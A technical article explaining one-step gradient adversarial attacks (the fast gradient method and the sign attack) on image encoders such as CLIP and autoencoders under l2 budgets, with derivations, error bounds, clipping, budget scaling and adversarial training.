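# One-step gradient attacks on neural encoders within an l2 budget

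## What an encoder is and what it means to attack one

An encoder is a neural network, or the first part of one, that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into a vector. This vector is a fixed-length list of numbers that later computation uses in place of the input. It describes the input's features, which are the properties the later computation needs. An encoder can represent more features than its vector has entries, which researchers call superposition.

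Changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice can make this vector, and any decision based on it, badly wrong. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such a change. One of the simplest computes a single gradient, scales it to a chosen length and adds it to the input. How close this comes to the most harmful change of the same length is an optimisation question that needs a few definitions to state.

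### Three encoders

In an image classifier, the layers before the final linear layer act as an encoder, turning pixels into features. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, define the representation R(x) of an image x as the activations of the second-to-last layer, a vector usually far shorter than the image. They also showed that in ordinarily trained networks, these vectors only loosely track what a person sees. They took two unrelated images and altered the first to bring its representation as close as possible to the second's. The altered image still looked like the first, but its features nearly matched those of the second.

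An autoencoder pairs an encoder φ with a decoder ψ. The encoder compresses an input x with d coordinates into a latent vector with n coordinates, typically with n < d, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that vector, so the network computes ψ(φ(x)). Engineers use autoencoders for image compression, denoising and anomaly detection, none of which requires class labels. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs must respond weakly or not at all to some input directions, and that training can widen the gap between those directions and the ones it amplifies.

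The third example is a pretrained encoder that other systems reuse as is. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that map into the same space, so that a photograph and a fitting caption have nearby vectors. To classify a photograph with CLIP, one encodes a sentence of the form "A photo of ..." for each class and picks the sentence whose vector makes the smallest angle with the photograph's. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two vision-language models from 2023, connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model and keep the encoder's weights frozen.

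Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked LLaVA on two captioning and two question-answering tasks, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. The attack cut LLaVA's average score, which combines caption quality and answer accuracy, from 76.2 to 1.0. They then replaced only the image encoder with a version they had fine-tuned to resist attack. The average under attack rose to 26.3, but the average on clean images fell to 65.0. Much of the weakness is therefore in the encoder, and other systems that use the same encoder are likely to share it.

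### Length, budget and gradient

Write the change to the input as a vector δ, the perturbation. Its Euclidean length, or l2 norm, is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}.$$

The l2 budget ε is the maximum l2 length of a perturbation, so the allowed perturbations form a ball of radius ε. The main alternative to the l2 norm is the l∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The perturbation (3, 4) has l2 length 5 and l∞ length 4.

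With an l2 budget of ε, an attacker can change a single pixel value by ε or spread the change over all d pixel values, changing each by ε/√d. An l∞ limit of ε allows every pixel value to change by ε at once, so the allowed set is a cube, and leaving one value unchanged does not allow a larger change to another. The LLaVA figures above come from an l∞ limit, so they do not carry over to an l2 budget with the same ε.

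The gradient of a function at x is the vector of its partial derivatives, one for each input coordinate. It points in the direction in which the function rises fastest over a very short step, and its length is the rate of that rise. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute derivatives in training, computes this gradient in one backward pass. An attack adjusts the input while holding the weights fixed, the reverse of training. The gradient describes the function only at x, and the function may behave quite differently a distance ε away.

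### The problem the attacker tries to solve

Let L be the attack objective, the quantity that the attacker wants to raise. For a classifier this is usually the loss on the correct label. For an autoencoder it could be the reconstruction error, and for CLIP the distance between the feature vectors before and after the change. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

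For images, every pixel value must also stay within its legal range. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) compare this fixed-budget problem with that of finding the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. They consider the fixed-budget problem easier because an attacker can scale back a perturbation that exceeds the length limit, but has no comparably simple way to ensure that the network errs. One-step attacks address the fixed-budget problem.

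The "worst-case" perturbation is the one that attains this maximum over the entire ball. It depends on the input, the objective and the budget, so changing any of them can change it. It is also very different from a typical perturbation. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), reports that random noise causes errors only a small fraction of the time, while a step in a computed attack direction causes many.

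For a deep network, finding the worst case exactly is rarely practical. L is a bumpy function of δ with many local maxima, and a search that follows the gradient uphill stops at whichever one it reaches. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* sorts the available methods by what they establish about the true maximum:

- Gradient search produces one allowed perturbation, so the value of L it achieves is a lower bound on the maximum.
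- Exact combinatorial solvers find the maximum itself, but they are extremely slow.
- Convex relaxations replace the problem with a looser one that is easier to solve, which gives an upper bound that no allowed perturbation can exceed.

A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none, because the search may have missed a harmful perturbation within the budget. Only a low enough upper bound (or an exact solution) can prove that no such perturbation exists.

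In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a handwritten-digit classifier they had trained to withstand l∞ attacks. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly under attack, was 93.2% against a search of 40 gradient steps and 89.3% against a search of 100 steps, restarted from 20 random points. The network was the same in both tests, so the higher figure was partly due to the weaker search.

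The same work gives some reason to trust a thorough gradient search. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They accepted that an isolated higher maximum might still exist, but conjectured that gradient-based attacks would not find a much higher one.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue that existing attacks on autoencoders often find poor perturbations because some layers nearly cancel certain directions, which shrinks the gradient as it passes back to the input. They designed an objective to restore the lost signal, and attacks using it did significantly more damage under the same limits. Some of the autoencoders' apparent robustness had therefore arisen because earlier attacks had failed to find good directions.

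### What the attacker knows and wants

Backpropagating to the input requires the network's weights, so these attacks assume white-box access. Rony and colleagues define this as perfect knowledge of the architecture and the learned weights, and a tutorial from HdM Stuttgart (2020) describes an attacker who has the model. This assumption is realistic for CLIP, whose weights anyone can download, but may be far-fetched for a company's private classifier. Researchers also have a reason to assume white-box access where it is unrealistic, because if no perturbation within the budget does harm, the attacker's knowledge makes no difference.

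An attacker without the weights, in what is called the black-box setting, can attack a similar network and hope that the perturbation also works on the real one, or can estimate the gradient from outputs alone. The robustness library's *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, a guide to the code behind the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, includes such an estimator. It evaluates the function at many randomly shifted copies of the input and adds up the shifts, each weighted by the function's value at that copy. The guide's example uses 100 evaluations for each gradient, whereas an attacker who has the weights needs one backward pass.

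An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong outcome, while a targeted attack must produce the outcome the attacker chose. The target is a class when the model is a classifier, but for an encoder it is more often another input whose features the attacker tries to reproduce. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes such an attack by Sabour and colleagues. Without needing a target label, they perturbed a source image within an l∞ limit until its activations at a chosen hidden layer resembled those of a target image.

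For autoencoders, *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018) distinguishes attacks that make the decoder reconstruct a particular wrong input from attacks that only spoil the reconstruction. The first kind, targeted attacks, can be difficult. In the experiments of *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016), pushing the output directly towards a target image only blurred the reconstruction, but targeting the latent vector instead worked.

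The maximisation problem covers both kinds of attack. For a targeted attack, L is the negative distance to the target features, so increasing L moves the encoder's output closer to them.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard iterative attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an l2 budget its update is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_x L(x+\delta_t).$$

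Here α is the step size and Π_ε is the projection onto the ball. Projection leaves a vector unchanged if its length is at most ε, and otherwise shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. Each round computes the gradient at the current perturbed input, divides it by its length, moves a distance α in that direction, and projects. With ε = 1 and α = 0.4, two steps from the original input cannot leave the ball. Three steps in the same direction would reach length 1.2, which projection shrinks to 1. The word "descent" is a little misleading because the attack increases L, which is equivalent to descending on −L.

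Dividing the gradient by its length matters because that length varies widely. Rony and colleagues note that when a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, the loss starts very low and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to find one step size that suits raw gradients throughout.

The robustness library implements the same update but adds a tiny constant to the gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero, so an input with zero gradient stays where it is. It also clips pixel values to their legal range after projecting. Clipping can only move a pixel back towards its original value, so the perturbation stays within budget, though it may be shorter than ε.

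For an l∞ limit, the update uses the sign of each gradient entry instead of the normalised gradient, and projection clips each coordinate separately. Mądry and colleagues used this form, and *LORE* (2025), which aims to make visual encoders robust, still presents it as the prominent example of an attack on models like CLIP.

PGD can begin at δ₀ = 0 or at a random point inside the ball (a random start). The main argument for a random start comes from networks trained on attacked inputs. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, such a network can learn a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the data points and steep very close by. If an attack starts at the data point, its first gradient then gives little information about which direction to move.

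With δ₀ = 0, α = ε and a single round, PGD reduces to the one-step l2 attack, ε·g/‖g‖.

### Training against an attack

Attacks have a second use, in adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after an attacker has done their worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta)\right].$$

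In practice the programmer draws a batch of inputs, attacks each one using the current weights, updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs, and repeats. The justification is Danskin's theorem, roughly that the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the maximising point. The theorem requires the true maximiser, but an attack only approximates it. According to the tutorial, the procedure works better the closer the attack comes to the true maximum. In the tutorial's demonstration, a small network for handwritten digits misclassified 71% of test images under a 20-step l∞ attack after ordinary training, and 2.8% after adversarial training.

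An encoder can be trained the same way without labels. To make CLIP more robust, Schlarmann and colleagues searched for the perturbed version of each training image whose vector lay furthest from the one the original CLIP gave the clean image. They then adjusted the weights to bring that vector back toward the original one. They used ten PGD steps per image and two passes over the ImageNet photographs, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. A one-step attack adds one gradient computation to every weight update instead of ten, which is a large part of the appeal of one-step attacks in training.

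## Deriving the worst-case direction from the gradient

The formula ε·g/‖g‖ can also be derived without PGD by replacing the attack objective L with its linear approximation at the input x, then solving the attacker's problem exactly for that approximation.

### The l2 case

The first-order Taylor expansion of L around x is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta,$$

where g is the gradient of L at x and g·δ is the dot product, g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d. Since L(x) does not depend on δ, the attacker only needs to make the dot product as large as possible. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large it can get:

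$$g\cdot\delta \;\le\; \|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2.$$

The first inequality becomes an equality only if δ points in the same direction as g, and the second only if δ uses the whole budget. Provided g is not zero, exactly one perturbation does both:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

A perturbation of length ε along the gradient g raises the linear approximation by ε‖g‖. A perturbation of the same length at an angle θ to the gradient raises it by ε‖g‖cos θ, so an error of 10 degrees loses about 1.5% of the gain and an error of 60 degrees loses half.

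The argument does not require δ to be a change to pixels. *Vaccine* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning language models, proves the same result for perturbations to the vectors inside a network, at several layers at once. The proof joins the layers' gradients into one vector and divides by its l2 norm, so a layer with a larger gradient gets a larger share of the budget.

For some objectives, the linear approximation gives the exact worst-case perturbation. A two-class linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, and its loss depends only on that score. The worst perturbation therefore pushes the score furthest in the wrong direction, and a step along the gradient does that at any budget. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) point out in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* that this case does not cover linear regression in general, because there the attacker maximises the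 size of an error, which is a convex, nonlinear function of the perturbation.

### The lp family and the sign attack

The lp norm of δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). It equals the l2 norm at p = 2 and approaches the l∞ norm as p grows. For a limit on this norm, Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz: if 1/p + 1/q = 1, then g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p. The perturbation that reaches this limit has the entries

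$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)},$$

and its first-order gain is ε‖g‖_q.

The exponent 1/(p−1) determines how evenly the perturbation spreads over the coordinates. Suppose one gradient entry is ten times as large as another. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the first coordinate moves ten times as far as the second. At p = 4 the exponent is 1/3, and it moves only about 2.2 times as far. As p goes to infinity the exponent goes to 0, the magnitudes drop out, and every coordinate with a nonzero gradient entry moves by the full ε. What remains is

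$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g),$$

the sign attack (FGSM), with a first-order gain of ε‖g‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

As p approaches 1, the whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest gradient entry. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) shows that if several entries tie for the largest, the formula in the limit divides the budget equally among them. Any other division among them would gain as much. Some newer attacks combine these solutions. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) computes the l1, l2 and l∞ steps from the same gradient and then searches for the best of the three at each pixel.

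The sign attack came before the general family it belongs to. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it to support the claim that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. Other researchers had suspected that the cause was deep networks being too nonlinear. If a linear unit has n weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. That shift grows with n, although no single input moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues then linearised the training loss of a neural network and obtained the step ε·sign(g), which is exact for logistic regression. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression model distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

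Three papers developed the l2 version in 2015. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) defined the worst-case perturbation under an l2 limit as the one that most changes the network's output probabilities, so finding it requires no label. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) then listed the solutions for the l2, l∞ and l1 norms, and Lyu and colleagues derived the general formula with Lagrange multipliers and identified the sign attack as its p = ∞ case. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) gives the l2 and l∞ formulas and presents both as approximations, because the exact worst case generally has no closed form.

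The l2 step has several names. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues called it the "Fast Gradient L2" method. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* lists a "Fast Gradient Value" method, which uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. The usual name today is the fast gradient method (FGM).

### Why the attack divides by the gradient's length

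A simpler attack would add ε·g to the input without dividing by the gradient's length. It moves the input in the same direction, but the distance depends on that length, which may be tiny. AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial with code, tries this on a classifier of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, each made up of 3,072 numbers. On the tutorial's sample images, the gradients had lengths between 0.000002 and 0.003, whereas two points in the image space are typically 18 to 40 apart. Even with ε = 1, the step would move an image by at most 0.003. The attack mostly failed, and dividing by the gradient's length made it far more successful.

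Gradients can also be long. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) measured gradient lengths of up to 85 on a different CIFAR-10 classifier. With the same multiplier, step lengths on the two networks would differ by a factor of more than ten million.

The chain rule explains why confident classifiers have short gradients. For the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), the gradient is

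$$g = (f(x) - y)\,\nabla_x z(x),$$

where z(x) holds the scores the network gives the classes, f(x) the probabilities it computes from them, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, every entry of f(x) − y is close to 0, and the whole gradient shrinks with it. The input may still be easy to attack. In a two-class classifier this factor only rescales the gradient, so it cancels when the attacker divides by the length, and the step is the same whether the classifier is 90% or 99.9999% sure.

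With more classes, the direction also depends on f(x) − y, and therefore on which wrong classes share the remaining probability. Lyu and colleagues showed this by magnifying the l2 perturbations of some handwritten digits tenfold. A 3 came to look more like an 8, and a 2 lost its bottom right corner and became a 7.

The normalisation is easy to leave out, so a robustness figure is reliable only if the attack was implemented correctly. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), which documents a software library of reference attacks, warns that a good benchmark result may only reflect a weak implementation of the attack. The report's own printed formula for the sign attack omits the sign, leaving the raw step ε·g. Code written from that formula would run the attack that failed in the AI Village tutorial.

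### The algorithm

The attack needs the network with fixed weights, the input x, the objective L, the budget ε, a tiny constant τ and the range [a, b] of valid input values.

1. Copy x and turn on derivative tracking for the copy.
2. Run the network on the copy and compute L(x).
3. Backpropagate from L to the input to get the gradient g.
4. Compute the gradient's length, n = √(g₁² + … + g_d²).
5. Set δ = ε·g/(n + τ).
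6. Add δ to x, then replace every value below a with a and every value above b with b.
7. Return the result.

In practice the programmer attacks a batch of inputs at once, so step 4 has to compute the gradient's length separately for each input. Dividing by the length of the whole batch's gradient would leave most inputs with a perturbation much shorter than ε.

The constant τ prevents division by zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) uses τ = 10⁻¹² on the ImageNet photographs, but adds it to the absolute value of each gradient entry rather than to the gradient's length. The constant has to be far smaller than the gradients. For a gradient of length 0.000002, τ = 10⁻¹² makes no noticeable difference, but τ = 10⁻⁵ would shorten the step to a sixth of ε. If the objective has a zero gradient at the clean input, as feature distance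 does, the attack returns x unchanged.

Clipping in step 6 can shorten the perturbation considerably. Suppose an input has two values, x = (1, 0.5), with a valid range from 0 to 1, a gradient of (0.8, 0.6) and ε = 0.5. The attack computes δ = (0.4, 0.3). The first value is at its maximum, so clipping cancels that part of the change and leaves (0, 0.3). This reduces the perturbation's length from 0.5 to 0.3 and its first-order gain from 0.5 to 0.18. Images with many pure black or pure white pixels are especially prone to this shortening.

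Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to recover the lost length. Multiplying the gradient by a larger number η lengthens the step but also pushes more values to their limits, so programmers had been finding the right η by trial and error, with a binary search. Rauber and Bethge noticed that the squared length after clipping is a piecewise linear function of η²:

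$$\sum_i \min\left(\eta^2 g_i^2,\; s_i^2\right),$$

where s_i is the distance from value i to its limit in the direction of the step. Their algorithm sorts the values by the η at which each reaches its limit, finds the linear piece on which the sum equals ε², and solves for η directly. In the two-value example this gives the perturbation (0, 0.5), which uses the whole budget and gains 0.3.

The rescaled step is also the exact solution of the linearised problem with the valid range added as a second constraint. At the optimum, each value either is at its limit or has moved in proportion to its gradient entry, as in the rescaled step.

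### Four directions compared

The choice of direction matters more when the gradient's entries are more uneven in size. For an input with 100 coordinates, a gradient with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1 has an l2 length of √(100 + 99) ≈ 14.1, and its absolute entries sum to 109.

The l2 attack gains 14.1ε to first order. It moves the first coordinate by 0.71ε and each of the others by 0.071ε, so the first coordinate accounts for half of the perturbation's squared length. The sign direction, scaled to the same l2 length, moves every coordinate by ε/10 and gains (10 + 99)·ε/10 = 10.9ε.

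Random directions do much worse. Goodfellow and colleagues note that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it lowers the objective about as often as it raises it. Its typical effect follows from an observation by Lyu and colleagues, who model noise that spreads equally over all d dimensions. Noise of length ε then has a typical component of only ε/√d along any one direction. Here that means a typical gain or loss of 14.1ε/√100 ≈ 1.4ε, a tenth of what the gradient direction achieves. (This is a root-mean-square value.)

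The ranking changes if the limit applies to the largest change in any coordinate:

| Direction | First-order gain at l2 length ε | First-order gain if no coordinate moves by more than c |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 14.1ε | 19.9c |
| Sign of the gradient | 10.9ε | 109c |
| Largest gradient entry only | 10ε | 10c |
| Random signs (typical size, either direction) | 1.4ε | 14.1c |

Each attack is stronger under the norm it is derived from. Under the l∞ limit, the sign attack gains more than five times as much as the gradient direction, which changes 99 coordinates by only a tenth of the allowed amount. AI Village found the sign attack the most effective of its three "with the same epsilons as before". At the same ε, however, a sign step on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 55ε, while the normalised step has length ε.

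At equal l2 length, the sign direction keeps a fraction of the gain equal to the cosine of its angle to the gradient:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2\sqrt{d}}.$$

In the example, the cosine is 10.9/14.1 ≈ 0.77, an angle of about 39 degrees. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) derive the formula in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* and use it to argue that sign-based attacks waste part of each step. The cosine is 1 if all the entries have the same magnitude, and it approaches 1/√d as a single entry dominates. If the entries follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it is about 0.80 when d is large.

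Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign with a rescaled gradient in existing attacks, while keeping the l∞ limit. The modified untargeted attacks did better by 9.5% on average, and by up to 27.5%, on networks whose weights the attacker did not have. These were mostly iterative attacks with small steps, which seldom reach the l∞ limit early on, so the result does not contradict the table.

### How far one step can fall short

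So far the gains are gains in the linear approximation. To bound the error on the real objective, suppose that the gradient changes at a rate of at most K, meaning that the gradients at any two points in the ball differ by at most K times the distance between the points. Moving from x to x + δ in a straight line, the gradient drifts away from g by at most K times the distance covered so far. Adding up the effect of this drift along the path gives

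$$\left|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\,\right| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}K\varepsilon^2.$$

No perturbation within the budget can therefore raise L by more than ε‖g‖ + Kε²/2. The one-step attack has a first-order gain of ε‖g‖, so it raises L by at least ε‖g‖ − Kε²/2. These bounds differ by Kε², so one step falls short of the true maximum by at most that amount. Finlay and colleagues prove, without giving the constant, that the l2 attack and the sign attack each reach the maximum up to an error of order ε².

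Take ‖g‖ = 1 and K = 2. At ε = 0.1 the first-order gain is 0.1 and the approximation is off by at most 0.01. One step gains at least 0.09 and no perturbation gains more than 0.11, so the attack is certain to achieve at least 82% of the largest possible gain. This is a tight bound for most purposes. At ε = 1 the first-order gain is 1, but the error can also be as large as 1. One step might gain nothing while the best perturbation gains up to 2, so the bound is useless. (Some curved losses do leave the step with no gain at all.)

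The guarantee depends on the ratio r = Kε/‖g‖, the largest possible change in the gradient divided by its original length. For r < 2, the guaranteed share of the maximum is (2 − r)/(2 + r), and for r ≥ 2 there is no guarantee.

This is hard to turn into a certificate for a real network, because K has to hold everywhere in the ball. Sampling points gives only a lower bound on K, and upper bounds computed from the weights tend to be enormous. Finlay and colleagues had the same problem with an easier quantity, the rate at which a network's output changes. The standard upper bound, a product of the layers' norms, was between 10¹² and 10²³, while the largest values they found by sampling were around 10.

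Many networks have no finite K. Roth and colleagues consider networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The class scores of such a network are exactly linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units, but the gradient of the scores jumps at the border between regions, so the bound applies only to a ball that stays inside one region.

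The bound can also be much too loose. Consider a two-class linear classifier with a weight vector of length 10, an input that it classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence, and ε = 1. The gradient has length 0.01 at the input, but it changes at a rate of up to 25 within the ball, so the bound allows a shortfall of 25. The actual shortfall is zero, because one gradient step finds the worst-case perturbation for this classifier. That step raises the loss from 0.001 to 3.1, about 300 times the increase that the linear approximation predicts. The approximation can therefore give the best direction even when it badly misestimates the gain.

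Mehouachi and Jabari give a condition that concerns the direction itself. If the worst perturbation lies on the surface of the ball, as it must when the loss is convex there, it satisfies

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g(x+\delta)}{\|g(x+\delta)\|_2},$$

where g(x + δ) is the gradient at the perturbed input. Putting δ = 0 into the right-hand side gives the one-step attack, and putting each result back in gives a sequence of further attempts. They show that the sequence converges if 2Kε/‖g‖ is below 1. In the example with K = 2, this quantity is 0.4 at ε = 0.1 and 4 at ε = 1.

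An attacker can use the same equation to check the one-step perturbation with one more backward pass. If the gradient at the perturbed input points in the same direction as the gradient at the clean input, the perturbation satisfies the equation, and repeating the calculation would not change it. But when 2Kε/‖g‖ is 1 or more, the equation can have several solutions, and the attack may have found one that is not the worst case.

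## What a given l2 budget means

Whether one gradient step comes close to the worst case depends on ε, but how large a change a given ε allows depends on the images and how the inputs are scaled. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, ε = 0.5 is a faint change. On traffic sign images of the same size, it can be more than half the distance between two signs of different types. If a programmer rescales the inputs first, the same ε may change the pixels by only a quarter as much.

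### Four ways to set ε

Most benchmarks use the same absolute l2 budget for every input. This makes results on one dataset easy to compare, but the budget is a larger fraction of some inputs' length than of others'. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values. If their root-mean-square value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has length 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 27.7, and a budget of 0.5 is 1.8% of that. If the pixel values are one-fifth as large, the same budget is 9% of the image's length.

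An attacker can instead set ε to a fixed fraction of each input's length, ε = ρ‖x‖. This budget scales with the units, but it depends on where zero lies. A black image has length zero and gets no budget, while a white image gets the largest. The rule makes more sense for inputs in which zero means nothing is present, such as a list of feature strengths. The fraction may also vary with the dimension d, as in proofs about random networks that use a budget on the scale of ‖x‖/√d.

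A third rule sets the budget to a fraction of the average length m over a dataset or batch, ε = ρm, and uses it for every input. Experiments on toy autoencoders have used a 10% budget. Because the budget is scaled to the average length, the relative size of the perturbation, ρm/‖x‖, is larger for shorter inputs. For example, three inputs of length 1, 4 and 10 have an average length of 5, so a 10% budget gives ε = 0.5, which is 50% of the shortest input's length and 5% of the longest's. The shortest input will look fragile even if the encoder treats all three alike. If an input is shorter than ρm, the attacker can erase it and have budget left over, so a failure there is weak evidence about the encoder.

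If the budget is set from a batch average, it also depends on which inputs are in the batch. Adding a fourth input of length 25 raises the average to 10 and ε to 1, which equals the length of the shortest input.

The last approach looks for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each input. This gives one perturbation length per input instead of a success rate. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, notes that researchers usually summarise these lengths by their mean or median, and that the median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

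An attack on a classifier has an obvious definition of success, but for an encoder the researcher has to choose how much change in the output counts. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used pretrained image encoders to predict the activity that a photograph evokes in regions of the human brain, and attacked those predictions. In one experiment they fixed the change in predicted response at about 1.0 and raised ε until the attack reached it, so the resulting budgets depend on that target.

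### Dimension and scale

A perturbation of length ε has a root-mean-square change of ε/√d per value. For the 32×32 colour image, ε = 0.5 gives 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255, where 1/255 is the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the same ε gives only about 0.33/255.

An l2 budget has to grow with resolution to allow the same change to a picture. Enlarging an image from 32×32 to 224×224 turns each pixel into a block of 49, so the l2 length of any change grows by a factor of √49 = 7. A budget of 0.5 on the small image therefore corresponds to 3.5 on the large one.

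Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) observed this effect in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They adversarially trained encoders on ImageNet with l2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and reused the features on 12 other datasets. The best training budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, whose 32×32 images they had enlarged to ImageNet size, and about ten times smaller for the other datasets. When they shrank all the images to 32×32 before enlarging them again, the curves of accuracy against training budget lined up closely, so much of the difference in the best budget had come from image resolution.

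The same factor √d converts between the l2 and l∞ norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

On a 224×224 image, an l∞ limit of 3/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 388 × 3/255 ≈ 4.6. The sign attack reaches that length unless clipping or zero gradient entries shorten the perturbation. An l2 budget of 4.6 allows every perturbation within the l∞ limit, but also many outside it, such as one that turns a few black pixels white.

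Converting an l∞ guarantee into an l2 guarantee loses far more than the reverse. A classifier that withstands every l∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand l2 perturbations only up to length 8/255 ≈ 0.03, because a longer one could change a single value by more than 8/255.

Many programs standardise images before passing them to the network, subtracting the mean of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation s. Subtracting the mean does not change the length of a perturbation, but it changes ‖x‖ and therefore any budget set relative to ‖x‖. Dividing by s multiplies the perturbation's length by 1/s. With s around 0.25, which is typical for photographs, a change of length 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale has length 2 after standardisation. Code that applies ε = 0.5 to the standardised image therefore allows a change of length only 0.125 on the original scale.

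If the channels or features have different standard deviations, standardising also changes the direction of the attack. By the chain rule, the gradient for a standardised value is sg, where s is the standard deviation and g is the original gradient. Converting the step back to original units multiplies it by s again, so the attack moves each value in proportion to s²g instead of g. This hardly matters for photographs, because the three colour channels have similar standard deviations. For a table that mixes ages with incomes, the choice of units could determine which column the attack changes. The clipping limits must also change, from 0 and 1 to (0 − mean)/s and (1 − mean)/s.

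### Budgets in use

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known leaderboards. Its budgets come from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that the correct label should stay the same for every perturbed image. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks classifiers by performance against several kinds of attack, includes models trained with nearly the same l2 budget. All lengths in the table assume values from 0 to 1, and the ImageNet rows assume 224×224 images.

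| Use | Budget | Largest l2 length | Largest root-mean-square change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, l2 (Croce and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, l∞ (Croce and colleagues) | 8/255 | 1.7 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 models trained against l2 attacks (*MultiRobustBench*) | 0.5 or 128/255 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet leaderboard, l∞ (Croce and colleagues) | 4/255 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
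| l2-robust ImageNet models (Salman and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0.7/255 |
| | 3 | 3 | 2.0/255 |
| | 5 | 5 | 3.3/255 |
| Encoders as brain models, l2 (McNeal and Ratan Murty) | 5 | 5 | 3.3/255 |
| Encoders as brain models, l∞ (McNeal and Ratan Murty) | 3/255 | 4.6 | 3/255 |

Training with a larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified 75.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly after ordinary training. The versions that Salman and colleagues trained at ε = 1, 3 and 5 classified 70.4%, 62.8% and 56.1% correctly.

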